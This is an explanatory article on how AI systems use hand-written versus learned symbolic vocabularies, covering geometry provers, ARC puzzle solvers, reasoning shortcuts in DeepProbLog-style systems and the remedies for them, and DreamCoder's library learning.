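AlphaGeometry2 failed on two problems that its language can express. Both call for advanced techniques such as inversion, which swaps the inside and outside of a circle, and the engine has no rules for these. In principle it could solve the problems without them, but the proofs would be longer and need more added points. InternGeometry, a language-model agent presented in *Achieving Olympiad-Level Geometry Large Language Model Agent via Complexity Boosting Reinforcement Learning* (2025), later solved both, along with the 42 that AlphaGeometry2 had solved. These 44 are all the problems in the set that AlphaGeometry2's language can express. According to the paper, most of the remaining problems need computations that deduction engines of this type can't currently express, so better search will solve few, if any, more of them unless somebody extends the language again.

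It is less clear how much of the success is due to learning. HAGeo picks its extra points with hand-written heuristics instead of a network, and it solved 28 of the 30 problems on which AlphaGeometry had solved 25. A version that added points at random also solved 25. This comparison may overstate how well random choice works, since the systems may also differ in their engines and number of attempts. But it suggests that the language and the engine contributed more than the original result implied.

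In *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists*, Sinha, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) revived another hand-written method, an older technique that turns a geometry problem into polynomial equations and solves them by algebra. Combined with AlphaGeometry, it solved 27 of the 30 problems.

General-purpose models can attempt a problem without such a language. When Chervonyi and colleagues tested two of them, OpenAI's o1 and a reasoning version of Google's Gemini, neither solved any of the 50. But AI reasoning systems reached gold-medal level at the 2025 IMO, as Chollet, Knoop and colleagues note in *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). Chervonyi and colleagues also found that AlphaGeometry2's language model did about equally well whether it trained on the formal language or on ordinary English. Only the engine, which checks each step, needs the formal language.

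These predicates are about as easy to explain as primitives can be, but they transfer poorly. They work throughout plane geometry but not outside it, so a problem about a tetrahedron needs new ones.

### A grid puzzle as a short program

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, published ARC in 2019 to test how well a system handles problems it could not have prepared for. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2024) describe the format in *ARC Prize 2024*. Each puzzle has at least two demonstrations, typically three, that pair an input grid with an output grid. Grids measure up to 30 by 30 cells, and each cell has one of ten colours. The solver works out the rule and has two attempts at applying it to a new input. The puzzles assume only what small children know, such as what an object is and how to count. Two people who tried the original private test set scored 97% and 98%.

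Suppose that in every demonstration the output is the largest shape in the input, cut out and flipped left to right. (This puzzle is hypothetical.) The new input is the following grid, where 0 is the background colour:

```
0 0 0 0 0
0 3 0 0 7
0 3 0 0 7
0 3 3 0 0
0 0 0 0 0
```

A solution in the style of the DSL that Michael Hodel wrote for ARC takes four lines:

```
x1 = objects(I, T, F, T)
x2 = argmax(x1, size)
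x3 = subgrid(x2, I)
O  = vmirror(x3)
```

The first line finds the shapes in the input I. Its three true-or-false settings limit the search to shapes of a single colour, joined along edges rather than at corners, with the background left out. This gives an L of four cells in colour 3 and a bar of two cells in colour 7. The second line picks the larger shape, the L. The third cuts out the smallest rectangle around it, which has rows 3 0, 3 0 and 3 3. The last line reverses each row to give 0 3, 0 3 and 3 3.

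Hodel's DSL has well over a hundred functions like these, and he wrote programs in it by hand to solve the 400 public training puzzles. A hand-written language can therefore express much of ARC. This evidence is less conclusive because Hodel could see the puzzles while choosing the functions. Competition scores depend on secret puzzles, some of which may require an idea that the DSL can express only clumsily.

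### Why search over hand-written functions stalled

A person who sees the L and the bar thinks of "largest" almost at once, but a search program has to try combinations. The winner of the first ARC competition, in 2020, searched by brute force over what *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes as a library of hand-crafted primitives. It solved about 20% of the private puzzles, while no entry based on deep learning scored above 1%. Similar methods dominated for the next three years.

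By early 2024, the top score had risen only to 33%, and Chollet and colleagues attribute most of the advance in those years to better DSLs, Hodel's in particular. The obstacle was the growth, described earlier, in the number of possible programs. A search could also return a wrong program that fit every demonstration. For example, if the largest shape was always also the leftmost, the search could return "take the leftmost shape" instead of "take the largest shape".

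The different search programs also solved different puzzles. Between them, entries in the 2020 competition solved 49% of the private puzzles, more than double the best single score, and all of these entries used some form of brute-force search. Chollet and colleagues see this as a flaw in the test, because crude methods can solve many of the puzzles. The result also suggests that no single system covered everything that hand-written functions could handle. One brute-force entry eventually reached 40%.

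### From a fixed list to Python, and to programs inside a network

In 2024, Ryan Greenblatt used ordinary Python instead of the special language. He gave GPT-4o the demonstrations for each puzzle, had it write thousands of programs, ran them, and kept those that did best on the demonstrations. The model also revised the most promising failures. This method scored about 42%. Python has no built-in function for finding shapes in a grid, but a model trained on a lot of code can write one in a dozen lines, and can write a different one for a puzzle where shapes join at the corners.

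The gain over hand-written languages was small at first. Chollet and colleagues judged that the two approaches performed about equally well with similar amounts of computation. They estimated that Greenblatt's method would need roughly 100 million programs per puzzle to reach 85% accuracy.

Other entries that year used test-time training instead of writing programs. The system briefly retrains a language model on the puzzle's demonstrations, and the model then produces the output grid directly. The best of these entries reached 55.5%. In Chollet and colleagues' account, program search combines a few general primitives in long chains, while test-time training draws on a vast number of specialised building blocks in the network's weights and combines them only shallowly. Those building blocks are also learned primitives, but they have no names, and the system produces no program that a person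 could read.

Bonnet and Macfarlane, whose later work on learned operations was discussed above, tried an intermediate approach. Their system represents each program as a point in a continuous space that a network has learned, and uses random search and gradient descent to look for the point that best explains the demonstrations. This makes the search smoother, but these points are as hard to interpret as any other embedding.

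Predicting answers directly and writing programs tended to solve different puzzles. Each alone reached about 40%, and all the top scores in 2024 came from combining the two.

The 2025 competition moved to ARC-AGI-2, a harder set in the same format. According to Chollet and colleagues, the common theme that year was refinement, in which a system repeatedly improves a candidate solution based on feedback. One prize-winning system, SOAR, needs no hand-written DSL. It has a language model write and revise programs, then trains the model on its own attempts. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the competition, reports that SOAR scored up to 52% on the original puzzles, but Chollet and colleagues describe the figure as an improvement of up to 52%. Another entrant, Eric Pang, used a system that wrote Python and built a library of reusable pieces, so its vocabulary grew during the search.

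Test-time training still won the competition, with 24.03%. Commercial models had already scored higher, at greater expense. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025) reports that by late December 2025 the start-up Poetiq had used GPT-5.2 to reach 75% on the public puzzles.

A year later, the offline systems had caught up. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that four teams passed 85% on the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles and that Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25%. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another entry, in which independent agents write and test programs for each puzzle, and a further step then inspects the solutions and revises the candidate answers. The entry scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard with an open-source model and no internet access. Frieder credits the result to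 many complementary choices in design and training rather than to any one component.

### A vocabulary written during play

ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, replaces the static puzzles with small games. The player gets no instructions and has to discover the rules and the goal by acting. At first, leading models failed almost completely. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. By December, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 81.2% under the standard test conditions, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 100% with software that lets it keep its reasoning from one move to the next.

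| Version | Earlier score | Later score |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | 20%, 2020 winner | 55.5%, best entry in 2024, the last competition on this version |
| ARC-AGI-2 (2025) | 24.03%, 2025 winner | 91.25%, 2026 winner |
| ARC-AGI-3 (2026) | 0.43%, GPT-5.5 | 81.2% in the standard set-up, Claude Fable 5.2; 100% with retained reasoning, GPT-6.2 Astra |

A slightly earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, made up its own notation while playing. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* quotes some of the notes it carried forward. In one game, the line "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1" is a plan for moving two mechanisms, which the model named after their colours. Another note, "9−=(39,4)", records where to press on the screen to shorten mechanism 9. When the model could also run code, it wrote small libraries for individual games. For a maze with guards, it first wrote a pathfinding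 program, then added others for combat and moving patrols, and used one more to compare its predictions with what happened.

Nobody gave the model terms like "extend" or "patrol" for these games, so the notation counts as a learned abstraction. ARC Prize's staff could work out what it meant from the replays. But the notation is tailored to one game's mechanisms, and there is no evidence yet that the model reuses it in another.

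The most successful runs are also harder to inspect. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard set-up, where it had to rely on notes that people can read. It scored 99.9% when the software also preserved its internal reasoning between moves, but ARC Prize can't see that reasoning.

### Raven's matrices: learned relations without names

Raven's Progressive Matrices show a grid of pictures with one missing, and the test-taker chooses the picture that completes the pattern. Eren, Ezquerro and Özdenizci (2026) write in *Object-Centric Differentiable Logic Networks for Abstract Visual Reasoning* that the vocabulary of neuro-symbolic systems for such tests is "typically declared rather than discovered". Designers list the attributes or possible rules in advance. Many of the systems also need training images with labels for these attributes or rules, which limits them to tests that have such labels.

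Eren and colleagues built a system that learns relations from the correct answers. A network trained beforehand without labels splits each picture into objects. The system turns each object's embedding into a string of bits, each recording whether one of the embedding's numbers is above a threshold. It then compares every pair of objects using the same small look-up tables. A table with two input bits has four entries, one for each combination, and can represent any of 2⁴ = 16 logical functions, such as "both are 1" or "the two match". Further tables combine the results into a score for each candidate answer. Because the comparison is the same for all objects, the learned relations should carry over to new ones. In tests that included unfamiliar objects, the system was competitive with the best existing methods and had up to 52% fewer adjustable parameters.

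The inputs to these tables are thresholds on unnamed numbers, so a table may compute "the two match" without showing whether they match in shape, size or some mixture of both. This limits what anyone can learn by printing out the tables, even though they look more transparent than ordinary weights.

High scores on such tests can also mislead. Eren and colleagues cite earlier work in which a model saw only the candidate answers and still came close to the best accuracy of the time. It had learned patterns in how the test's designers constructed the wrong answers.

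### Whether people still need to write the list

The latest results on grid puzzles make it hard to argue that a system needs a hand-written list of operations. People still contribute, however. They designed Python's primitives, and a language model learns from an enormous amount of human code how programmers find connected regions or reflect an array. The model has many more operations to draw on than a hand-written list would provide, but they are in its training data instead of a file that someone can open.

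That data probably includes ARC itself. Chollet and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Deep Think puzzles as grids of numbers, without mentioning ARC or any colours. In its reasoning, the model still referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, which are ARC's colours for those numbers. The researchers conclude that the model had been trained on a lot of ARC data, although they can't tell how much this raised its score.

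Human-written code isn't strictly necessary either. CompressARC, a network with 76,000 parameters, starts from random weights and trains only on the puzzle it is trying to solve. It solved 20% of the original evaluation puzzles, the same share that the 2020 winner solved on the private set with its hand-written library. Faisal reports that a model with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, reached 35.69% on the public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard in 2026. These systems come closest to working without a human-designed vocabulary, though people still designed the networks. They are also among the hardest to explain, because their solutions exist only as weights.

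A broader argument against explicit symbols comes from cognitive science. In *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) examine three abilities that researchers have long taken as evidence that the human mind works with symbols. People combine familiar ideas in new ways, so anyone who understands "dogs chase cats" also understands "cats chase dogs". They produce sentences nobody has said before, and they learn from few examples, which requires useful assumptions about what to expect.

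Griffiths and colleagues argue that modern neural networks have abilities comparable to people's, at least when researchers judge both by the same standards. In one study of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, about 67% of the sentences it generated had a grammatical structure that no sentence in its training data shared. Networks trained on many small learning tasks can also pick up new rules from a few examples. The networks still make odd mistakes, and a change in capital letters or spelling can alter their behavior, but people aren't perfectly systematic either. If networks can do all this without built-in symbols, these abilities are no longer evidence that human minds have such symbols.

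Griffiths and colleagues concede that the networks learned from data that symbolic systems produced, such as grammatical sentences and computer code. They therefore still use symbols to describe the problem that a mind or a network has to solve, and use networks to explain how it reaches an approximate solution. Grammar, for example, can describe what a speaker has to get right even if no part of the speaker's brain stores grammatical rules.

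They also call for tests that show more clearly whether a system works with symbols, and mention grid-transformation puzzles as one promising type. Such tests have to differ enough from the models' training data. The first two versions of ARC are weak candidates because of Chollet and colleagues' finding about the colours.

Even if Griffiths and colleagues are right about what the mind is made of, engineers may have unrelated reasons to write vocabularies of explicit symbols. AlphaGeometry's engine needs predicates with fixed meanings so that it can derive each step from stated rules. If a network wrote equally good proofs in English, someone else would still have to check them.

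Cost is another reason. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger (2026) built an ARC solver without a neural network. It searches for short programs using pattern-matchers based on the basic knowledge that ARC assumes, and people can read all of its reasoning. It solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, far below the current best, but it needed only 30 seconds on an ordinary processor and $0.000035 per puzzle. When Case and Danger combined it with the neural system that won in 2025 with 24.03%, the combination scored 31.53% on the competition leaderboard. The two scores may come from different sets of puzzles, so the size of the gain is uncertain. Case and Danger propose that language models convert themselves into neuro-symbolic hybrids, and they don't recommend a return to purely symbolic AI.

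## Digit addition and driving: symbols that learn the wrong meaning

AlphaGeometry and the ARC solvers receive their input as symbols, so they don't have to learn what a point or a coloured cell is. A system that works from photographs does. In digit addition and driving, the two tasks in this section, people supply the names of the symbols and the rules that use them, and a network learns which images each name applies to. As in the leaf study, the system can give right answers even when its symbols have the wrong meanings, so they may be harder to explain than AlphaGeometry's predicates even though people named them.

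### Adding handwritten digits

DeepProbLog is a programming language that combines logical rules with neural networks. *DeepProbLog* (2018) introduced it with a task that researchers still use, which is to add two handwritten digits. The images come from MNIST, a standard collection of such digits. *Neural Probabilistic Logic Programming in DeepProbLog* (2019) gives the rule in one line:

```
addition(X, Y, Z) :- digit(X, X2), digit(Y, Y2), Z is X2 + Y2
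```

Images X and Y have the sum Z if X shows the digit X2, Y shows the digit Y2, and Z equals X2 + Y2. A neural network supplies the values of the predicate "digit" by giving each image a probability for each of the ten digits. The training pairs are labelled only with their sums. For a pair labelled 8, DeepProbLog adds up the probabilities of the nine digit pairs with that sum, from 0 + 8 to 8 + 0, and adjusts the network to raise the total.

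With the rule, DeepProbLog's network only has to recognise ten digits, while an ordinary network that goes straight from two images to a sum has to handle 100 combinations of digits. In the 2019 experiments, DeepProbLog learned faster than an ordinary network and became more accurate.

The training data doesn't directly show what a 3 looks like. In their 2026 overview, Marconato and colleagues consider a training set with two examples: a 4 and a 5 with the answer 9, and a 3 and a 2 with the answer 5. A network that reads 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4 gets both sums right. Ten ordered pairs of digits add up to 9 and six add up to 5, so 60 readings fit the data, and only one is correct.

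More varied examples remove the ambiguity. If the training set also contains two 5s with the answer 10, the network has to read 5 correctly, and therefore 4 as well. Adding a 5 and a 3 with the answer 8 means it also has to read 3 and 2 correctly. In the full task, where every pair of digits can occur, only the correct reading fits as long as the same network reads each image separately, because two identical digits give a different sum for each digit, from 0 for two 0s to 18 for two 9s. A network that processes both images together could still swap the left digit with the right one.

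A variant called MNIST-EvenOdd is designed to keep the ambiguity. Its training set contains selected pairs in which both digits are even or both are odd, and its test pairs combine an even digit with an odd one. *Right for the Right Reasons* (Andolfi and Giunchiglia, 2025) illustrates the problem with a training set that pairs 0 only with 6, and 2 only with 8. A network can read both 0 and 6 as 3, and both 2 and 8 as 5, and still get the correct sums of 6 and 10. If it then sees a 0 and a 2, it will answer 8 instead of 2.

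### Counting the wrong meanings

*Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) gave the first systematic analysis of such failures, known as reasoning shortcuts. Informally, the system gives correct answers that obey its rules but attaches the wrong meanings to its concepts.

For a formal definition, let g be the true values of the concepts in an image, and let a(g) be the values that the network outputs for it. The function a is called a remapping of the concepts. Let β(c) be the answer that the rules derive from a set of concept values c. The remapping a is a reasoning shortcut if

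a ≠ identity, and β(a(g)) = β(g) for every g in the training data.

The identity, a(g) = g, is the meaning the designers intended. Under this definition, more photographs of the same situations don't help, because a shortcut gives the right answer for those too.

The earlier driving example simplifies BDD-OIA, a collection of dashcam images, each labeled with the correct actions and the reasons for them. The example's rule uses two concepts, a red light and a pedestrian, so there are four possible situations.

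| True situation | Correct answer | Concept values that lead to this answer | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Go | Neither | 1 |
| Red light only | Stop | Red light only, pedestrian only, or both | 3 |
| Pedestrian only | Stop | Red light only, pedestrian only, or both | 3 |
| Both | Stop | Red light only, pedestrian only, or both | 3 |

A remapping assigns one output to each situation, so 1 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 remappings give perfect answers, even if the training data include all four situations. One of these is the intended meaning and the other 26 are shortcuts. For example, the network may swap the two concepts, or output "red light" whenever it detects either one.

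The number of remappings that give perfect answers grows quickly, because M combinations of concept values that lead to the same answer contribute a factor of M^M. If the system also has a "green light" concept, which the rule ignores, two of the eight combinations lead to "go" and six to "stop". This gives 2² × 6⁶ = 186,624 such remappings.

The design of the network can rule out many of them. Suppose one network sees only the traffic light and another sees only the people on the road. Each concept can then depend only on its own true value, which leaves 4 × 4 = 16 possible remappings of the two concepts. Only the intended one gives the right answers:

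- When there is neither a red light nor a pedestrian, both networks have to output "no", or the car would stop.
- When there is only a red light, the pedestrian network still outputs "no", so the light network has to output "yes".
- When there is only a pedestrian, the pedestrian network has to output "yes" for the same reason.

This argument holds only if the training data include all the situations it mentions. If pedestrians appear in the training images only at red lights, the pedestrian network can always output "no" without causing a mistake during training. The car will then fail to stop for someone who steps out at a green light.

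Digits are also easier to separate into individual inputs than the objects in a street scene. In a dashcam image, someone has to draw boxes around the objects or a detector has to find them, and detectors make mistakes. Even when the inputs are perfectly separated, some rules allow more than one interpretation of the symbols. If the task is to say whether two binary digits differ, a network that reads every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0 still gets every answer right.

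### A false explanation and a changed rule

Suppose the driving system outputs "red light" for pedestrians as well as for red lights. When a pedestrian crosses the road, the car stops, and its explanation is "I stopped for a red light". The decision is correct and follows from the rule, but the explanation is false, which someone who checked only the decisions would not notice.

The mistake becomes dangerous when the rule changes. The emergency rule mentioned earlier lets a vehicle pass a red light if there is no pedestrian on the road. If the same perception network is used in an ambulance, it will output "red light" and "no pedestrian" when someone is crossing, and the ambulance will drive on. The new rule is sensible and the network made no visible mistake in its original task, but its "red light" symbol doesn't transfer even to another driving task.

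A similar problem can arise when a system learns to act by trial and error. Marconato and colleagues describe a game in which the agent must reach a pickaxe and a gem before going to a door. The order of the two objects doesn't matter, so an agent that swaps their names plays just as well. That agent would go to the pickaxe by mistake in a later game that requires only the gem.

Shortcuts are harmless where people need only the answers and the rules stay the same.

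### Right answers with wrong concepts

To find out how often this happens, researchers compare a system's answers and its concepts with the correct ones. Galván-López, Upreti and colleagues (2026) did this in *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* for MNIST-EvenOdd and for Visual Sudoku, in which a system decides whether a 4 × 4 board of handwritten digits is a valid Sudoku. The rules of Sudoku treat all digits alike, so a valid board stays valid if you swap its 1s and 2s. A system could assign the four names to the four digits in 4! = 24 ways, all of which fit the rules equally well.

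The researchers tested an earlier method that learned only from answers, and their own method, which also had one labelled image of each digit.

| Task | Labelled images per digit | Correct answers | Correct digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual Sudoku | 0 | 75.8% | 31.8% |
| Visual Sudoku | 1 | 89.8% | 98.6% |
| MNIST-EvenOdd (mixed test pairs) | 0 | 5.1% | 27.3% |
| MNIST-EvenOdd (mixed test pairs) | 1 | 93.0% | 96.4% |

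Without labelled digits, the earlier method judged three quarters of the Sudoku boards correctly while reading the digits only slightly better than the 25% expected by chance. On MNIST-EvenOdd, both its readings and its answers were poor, because the test pairs mixed even and odd digits and the wrong readings no longer cancelled out. Testing on new combinations of the same concepts can therefore reveal a shortcut that may stay hidden when the test repeats the training situations.

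In *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, Takemura and Inoue (2026) found an even larger gap when the network never saw a labelled 6. It had to learn the digit from the rule that an image is a 6 if it looks like a 9 when turned upside down. The network can easily satisfy this rule by never classifying an upside-down image as a 9. A system trained with Semantic Loss, a common method that penalises outputs for breaking the rules, did this in every case and recognised none of the 6s. Takemura and Inoue's own method recognised 92.3% of them, and DeepStochLog recognised 97.7%. On a second handwriting dataset, these two scores fell to 42.4% and 56.6%.

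### When theory guarantees the right concepts

In a few situations, correct answers provably imply correct concepts. The simplest is when the rule gives every combination of concept values a different answer. For two concepts with values 0 or 1, the rule y = 2c₁ + c₂ produces the answers 0, 1, 2 and 3, so each answer reveals both concepts. The rule "stop if either is true" does not meet this condition, because it gives three of the four combinations the same answer.

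Most useful rules are less informative than this, but a more general result covers them too. If the count of shortcuts described above is zero, any system that fits the training answers perfectly has also learned the right concepts. A count of zero also rules out mixtures of shortcuts, in which the network might give "red light" and "pedestrian" a probability of 0.5 each. The result holds for systems that add up probabilities as DeepProbLog does, but not for every way of combining logic with networks. It assumes unlimited data and images that show the concepts unambiguously, and it covers only combinations of concepts that occur in training.

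Marconato and colleagues also report a guarantee for limited data, which Wang, Tsamoura and Roth proved in 2023. It applies when the same network reads k inputs separately and k identical inputs give a different answer for each concept value. Digit addition meets this condition, but the rule about whether two binary digits differ does not, because two 0s and two 1s give the same answer. When the condition holds, the error rate for concepts is at most roughly proportional to the k-th root of the error rate for answers. With two digits and 1% of answers wrong, the bound on digit errors is about 10%, depending on a constant. The number of examples needed for a concept error of ε grows at least as fast as 1/ε^k.

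Without such conditions, perfect answers don't limit how wrong the concepts can be, even with unlimited data. Every neuro-symbolic architecture that applies the same rules correctly allows the same shortcuts of the kind counted above, so switching to another one doesn't remove the basic problem.

### Labelling the concepts

The most direct remedy is to label the concepts in some of the training images and penalise the network when it gets them wrong. Marconato and colleagues compared remedies and reported that concept labels prevented all shortcuts on digit addition, on abstract patterns of shapes, and on a task based on CLEVR. On BDD-OIA, no remedy that researchers had tested, including concept labels, prevented all shortcuts.

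The amount of labelling required is part of the reason. In the worst case, a flexible network can fit the labelled combinations of concepts and still get the others wrong, so people would have to label every combination. BDD-OIA has 21 yes-or-no concepts, which gives 2²¹ (about 2.1 million) combinations. Stein and colleagues propose obtaining symbols by prompting, which might suggest having a large pre-trained model label the images instead, but such models also get some basic visual concepts wrong.

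Labelling only some of the concepts may achieve little. When Andolfi and Giunchiglia labelled every 4 and every 9 in MNIST-EvenOdd, DeepProbLog's F1 score for digits was 0.01. (For a digit such as 4, F1 combines the share of the system's "4" labels that are correct with the share of actual 4s it finds. A perfect score is 1.) The score rose to 0.96 when they also rewarded the network for using all its digits about equally often. That reward is easy to add, but by itself it also produced a score of 0.01.

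Another remedy that takes few resources is to add a second network that redraws the image from the concepts. This discourages the system from merging concepts, because the second network can't redraw both a 2 and a 5 from the symbol "4". The remedy doesn't prevent swaps, and DeepProbLog scored only 0.07 with it on MNIST-EvenOdd.

### One labelled example per concept

Andolfi and Giunchiglia found a way to get much more out of a few labels. Their network turns each image into an embedding, and the average embedding of the labelled images of a concept becomes its prototype. If there is only one labelled image, its embedding is the prototype. The probability that a new image x shows the concept c depends on the distance d between the image's embedding and each prototype:

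p(c | x) = exp(−d(x, c)²) / Σ_c′ exp(−d(x, c′)²)

Suppose there are only two prototypes, for 2 and 8, and the squared distances from a new image to them are 1 and 3. The image is then a 2 with probability 0.88. Training uses both the rule and the resemblance to the prototypes. If two images have the sum 10, nine pairs of digits fit the rule, from 1 + 9 to 9 + 1, and the pair whose prototypes are closest to the images gets the highest probability.

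With one labelled image per digit, DeepProbLog's F1 score on MNIST-EvenOdd rose from 0.04 to 0.96. On a task with coloured shapes, it rose from 0.25 to 0.94. This works well only when every concept has an example. In the shapes task, the score fell to 0.65 when one concept had no example and to 0.42 when two had none.

The method guarantees that one labelled image per concept excludes as many shortcuts as labelling that concept in every image, but only if the network's embeddings form a separate cluster for each concept. Embeddings of handwritten digits do this fairly well, but a street scene usually contains many concepts at once. On BDD-OIA, the F1 score rose only from 0.08 to 0.16 after all 21 concepts were labelled in 126 images, a total of 2,646 yes-or-no labels. Scores varied by about 0.15 between runs, so even this gain is uncertain. However, the network merged far fewer concepts than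 before.

Galván-López and colleagues' method also uses prototypes, but replaces the training formula that previously had to be designed for each new task. It stores a set of possible solutions, such as valid Sudoku boards, and gives more weight to those that resemble the labelled digits. The network then learns from the weighted solutions. On Visual Sudoku, this halved the training time with about the same accuracy. In the team's own runs on MNIST-EvenOdd, the new method averaged 96.4% correct digits, while Andolfi and Giunchiglia's averaged 85.4% because some runs fell back into shortcuts. Galván-López and colleagues leave BDD-OIA for future work.

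### Adding tasks and constraints

Instead of labelling concepts, people can train the network to give more than one answer about the same images. The pairs 4 and 5, and 3 and 2, allowed 60 readings when the network had to give only their sums. If it also has to say whether the first digit is larger than the second, 15 readings remain. If it has to give the sum and the product, four remain, because swapping the digits within either pair changes neither answer. Marconato and colleagues conclude that the sum and the product leave only the correct reading, but it takes all three answers to rule out the others.

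Each extra task needs its own set of correct answers, which are easy to generate for arithmetic. Nobody yet has a good general method for designing the tasks themselves. In driving, for example, someone would have to find another decision that depends differently on pedestrians and red lights.

Adding a constraint to the rules can take less work. In the driving example, the constraint could be that a traffic light is never red and green at the same time. The network would then break the constraint if it output "red light" for a pedestrian crossing in front of a green light. This works only if the training data include such scenes. In some tasks, such as arithmetic, there is no constraint to add because the rules are fixed.

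Takemura and Inoue tested this remedy with the digits 0 to 4. At first, the training data contained only four sums: 0 + 0 = 0, 0 + 1 = 1, 2 + 3 = 5 and 2 + 4 = 6. These determine 0 and 1, but a network can read 2 as 3, 3 as 2 and 4 as 3 without getting a sum wrong. A system called NeurASP read 41% of the digits correctly, about what it would score by getting every 0 and 1 right and everything else wrong. After the researchers added 0 + 2 = 2, which leaves only the correct reading, NeurASP reached 97%.

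Other systems improved less with the same addition to the training data. Takemura and Inoue's method rose from 41% to 68%, and reached 99.5% only after they added two more sums. A version of NeurASP with more compact rules stayed at 41% until it got another sum. DeepProbLog scored 0.2% throughout. A shortcut can't explain such a low score, because any reading of the digits that fits the sums gets 0 and 1 right. DeepProbLog probably failed to learn even the sums in this experiment. The theory describes systems that fit their training data perfectly, which training doesn't always produce.

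People can check the rules for shortcuts before training. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (Takemura, Inoue and Nishino, 2026) describes a program that searches for readings that satisfy the rules but differ from the intended one. If it finds any, a second program adds constraints to exclude them, in at most as many rounds as there are wrong readings. Deciding whether a set of rules is free of shortcuts is coNP-complete, so no known algorithm is fast in every case.

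In one of their examples, four kinds of image show 0, 1, 2 and 3. The only rules are that the images of 0 and 3 add up to 3, and so do the images of 1 and 2. If each image has to get a different digit, eight readings satisfy the rules. Labelling the image of 1 also determines the image of 2, which leaves two readings because 0 and 3 can still be swapped. (Takemura and colleagues give the number as four.) Labelling the image of 0 then leaves only the correct reading. In favourable cases like this, the number of labels needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of readings, but in the worst case people have to label every symbol that is still ambiguous.

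### Reporting uncertainty

If some shortcuts remain, the system can at least indicate which of its concepts are unreliable. Most systems don't, and they often assign very high confidence to concepts they have learned wrongly.

A 2024 method called bears trains several networks to give the right answers while disagreeing about the concepts. One network may label both pedestrians and red lights as "red light", while another labels both as "pedestrian". Their average is uncertain about these two concepts. If the rules and the data determine what "green light" means, all the networks agree on it, and the average stays confident. Five to ten networks are usually enough, but training them all takes more compute than training one.

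A single network has trouble expressing this kind of doubt, because most systems treat the concepts in an image as independent. Suppose a network has ruled out everything except a red light or a pedestrian, and gives each a probability of 0.5. If the concepts are independent, the probability that neither is present is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so the car gets a 25% chance of "go" although the network had ruled that out. NeSyDM, a 2026 method, avoids this with a diffusion model, which fills in the concepts step by step and can take the earlier ones into account. It needs only one model, and matches or improves on bears in how well its confidence reflects its accuracy.

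Neither method corrects the concepts by itself, but both reduce the labelling needed by showing people which concepts the system is least sure about. In experiments with the bears method, choosing what to label this way worked better than using the uncertainty of an ordinary neuro-symbolic system, which is often a poor indicator of where the mistakes are.

### Renaming the symbols and learning the rules

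People can correct the meanings of a network's symbols after training if the network has only swapped them. For example, if a Sudoku system consistently reads 1 as 2 and 2 as 1, a few labelled digits are enough to correct the names. But if a network outputs "red light" for both pedestrians and red lights, renaming the output can't distinguish them, and someone has to retrain the network.

The problem gets harder when the system learns its rules along with the meanings of its symbols. It can then combine wrong concepts with wrong rules, which Marconato and colleagues call a joint reasoning shortcut, and there can be far more of these than ordinary shortcuts. Some are only the harmless name swaps described earlier, with rules to match. Others give the right answers in training but fail on new combinations. Many of the remedies described above no longer help. Even with concept labels, the most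 direct remedy, a system can recognise every concept accurately and still learn the wrong rules.

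## DreamCoder: new functions built by compressing old solutions

DreamCoder learns new operations, whereas DeepProbLog learns which images its symbols apply to and keeps the rules people wrote for it. Most of DreamCoder's tasks involve lists, strings or numbers, so it seldom has to recognise anything in a picture. It starts with a short list of primitives, writes programs with them, and turns code that recurs in those programs into new functions.

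### One cycle of learning

Ellis, Wong and colleagues (2020) typically train DreamCoder on 100 to 200 tasks from one domain. It works through them in cycles, each with a "wake" phase and two "sleep" phases.

In the wake phase, DreamCoder searches for programs that solve the tasks. A task might contain the examples [7 2 3] → [4 3 8] and [3 8] → [9 4], where the rule is to add one to each number and reverse the list. A neural network estimates from the examples which functions the solution is likely to need. DreamCoder then tries programs in order of estimated probability. For each task, it keeps up to five working programs, favoring those that are short in its current language.

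In the first sleep phase, called abstraction, DreamCoder looks for code that the solutions share, which is often hidden. Suppose one program doubles every number in a list and another subtracts one from every number. Both loop through the list, but the loops don't match because they contain different arithmetic. DreamCoder therefore rewrites each program into equivalent forms, including one that moves the arithmetic outside the loop, which makes the two loops identical. The shared loop is "map", a standard function that applies any operation to every element of a list. There are about 10^14 ways to rewrite the programs in this example. DreamCoder stores them all in a graph of about a million nodes, which takes minutes to build, whereas listing them one by one would take centuries.

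The second sleep phase, called dreaming, trains the network that guides the search. A couple of hundred tasks are too few for this, so DreamCoder generates more. It builds random programs from the parts in its library, runs them to produce examples, and searches for the simplest program that fits each set of examples. The network learns to predict these solutions and the solutions to the real tasks. Early in training on drawing tasks, the random programs mostly draw single line segments. Later they combine larger shapes from the library, which gives the network more useful training data.

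### When a fragment becomes a function

DreamCoder adds a function to the library if this reduces the total length of the library and the solutions:

total cost = L(library) + Σ_i L(program_i | library)

L is description length. A program with probability p has length −log p, so programs that are less probable in the current language are longer. Minimising the total is therefore the same as finding the most probable library and solutions, if smaller libraries have higher prior probability.

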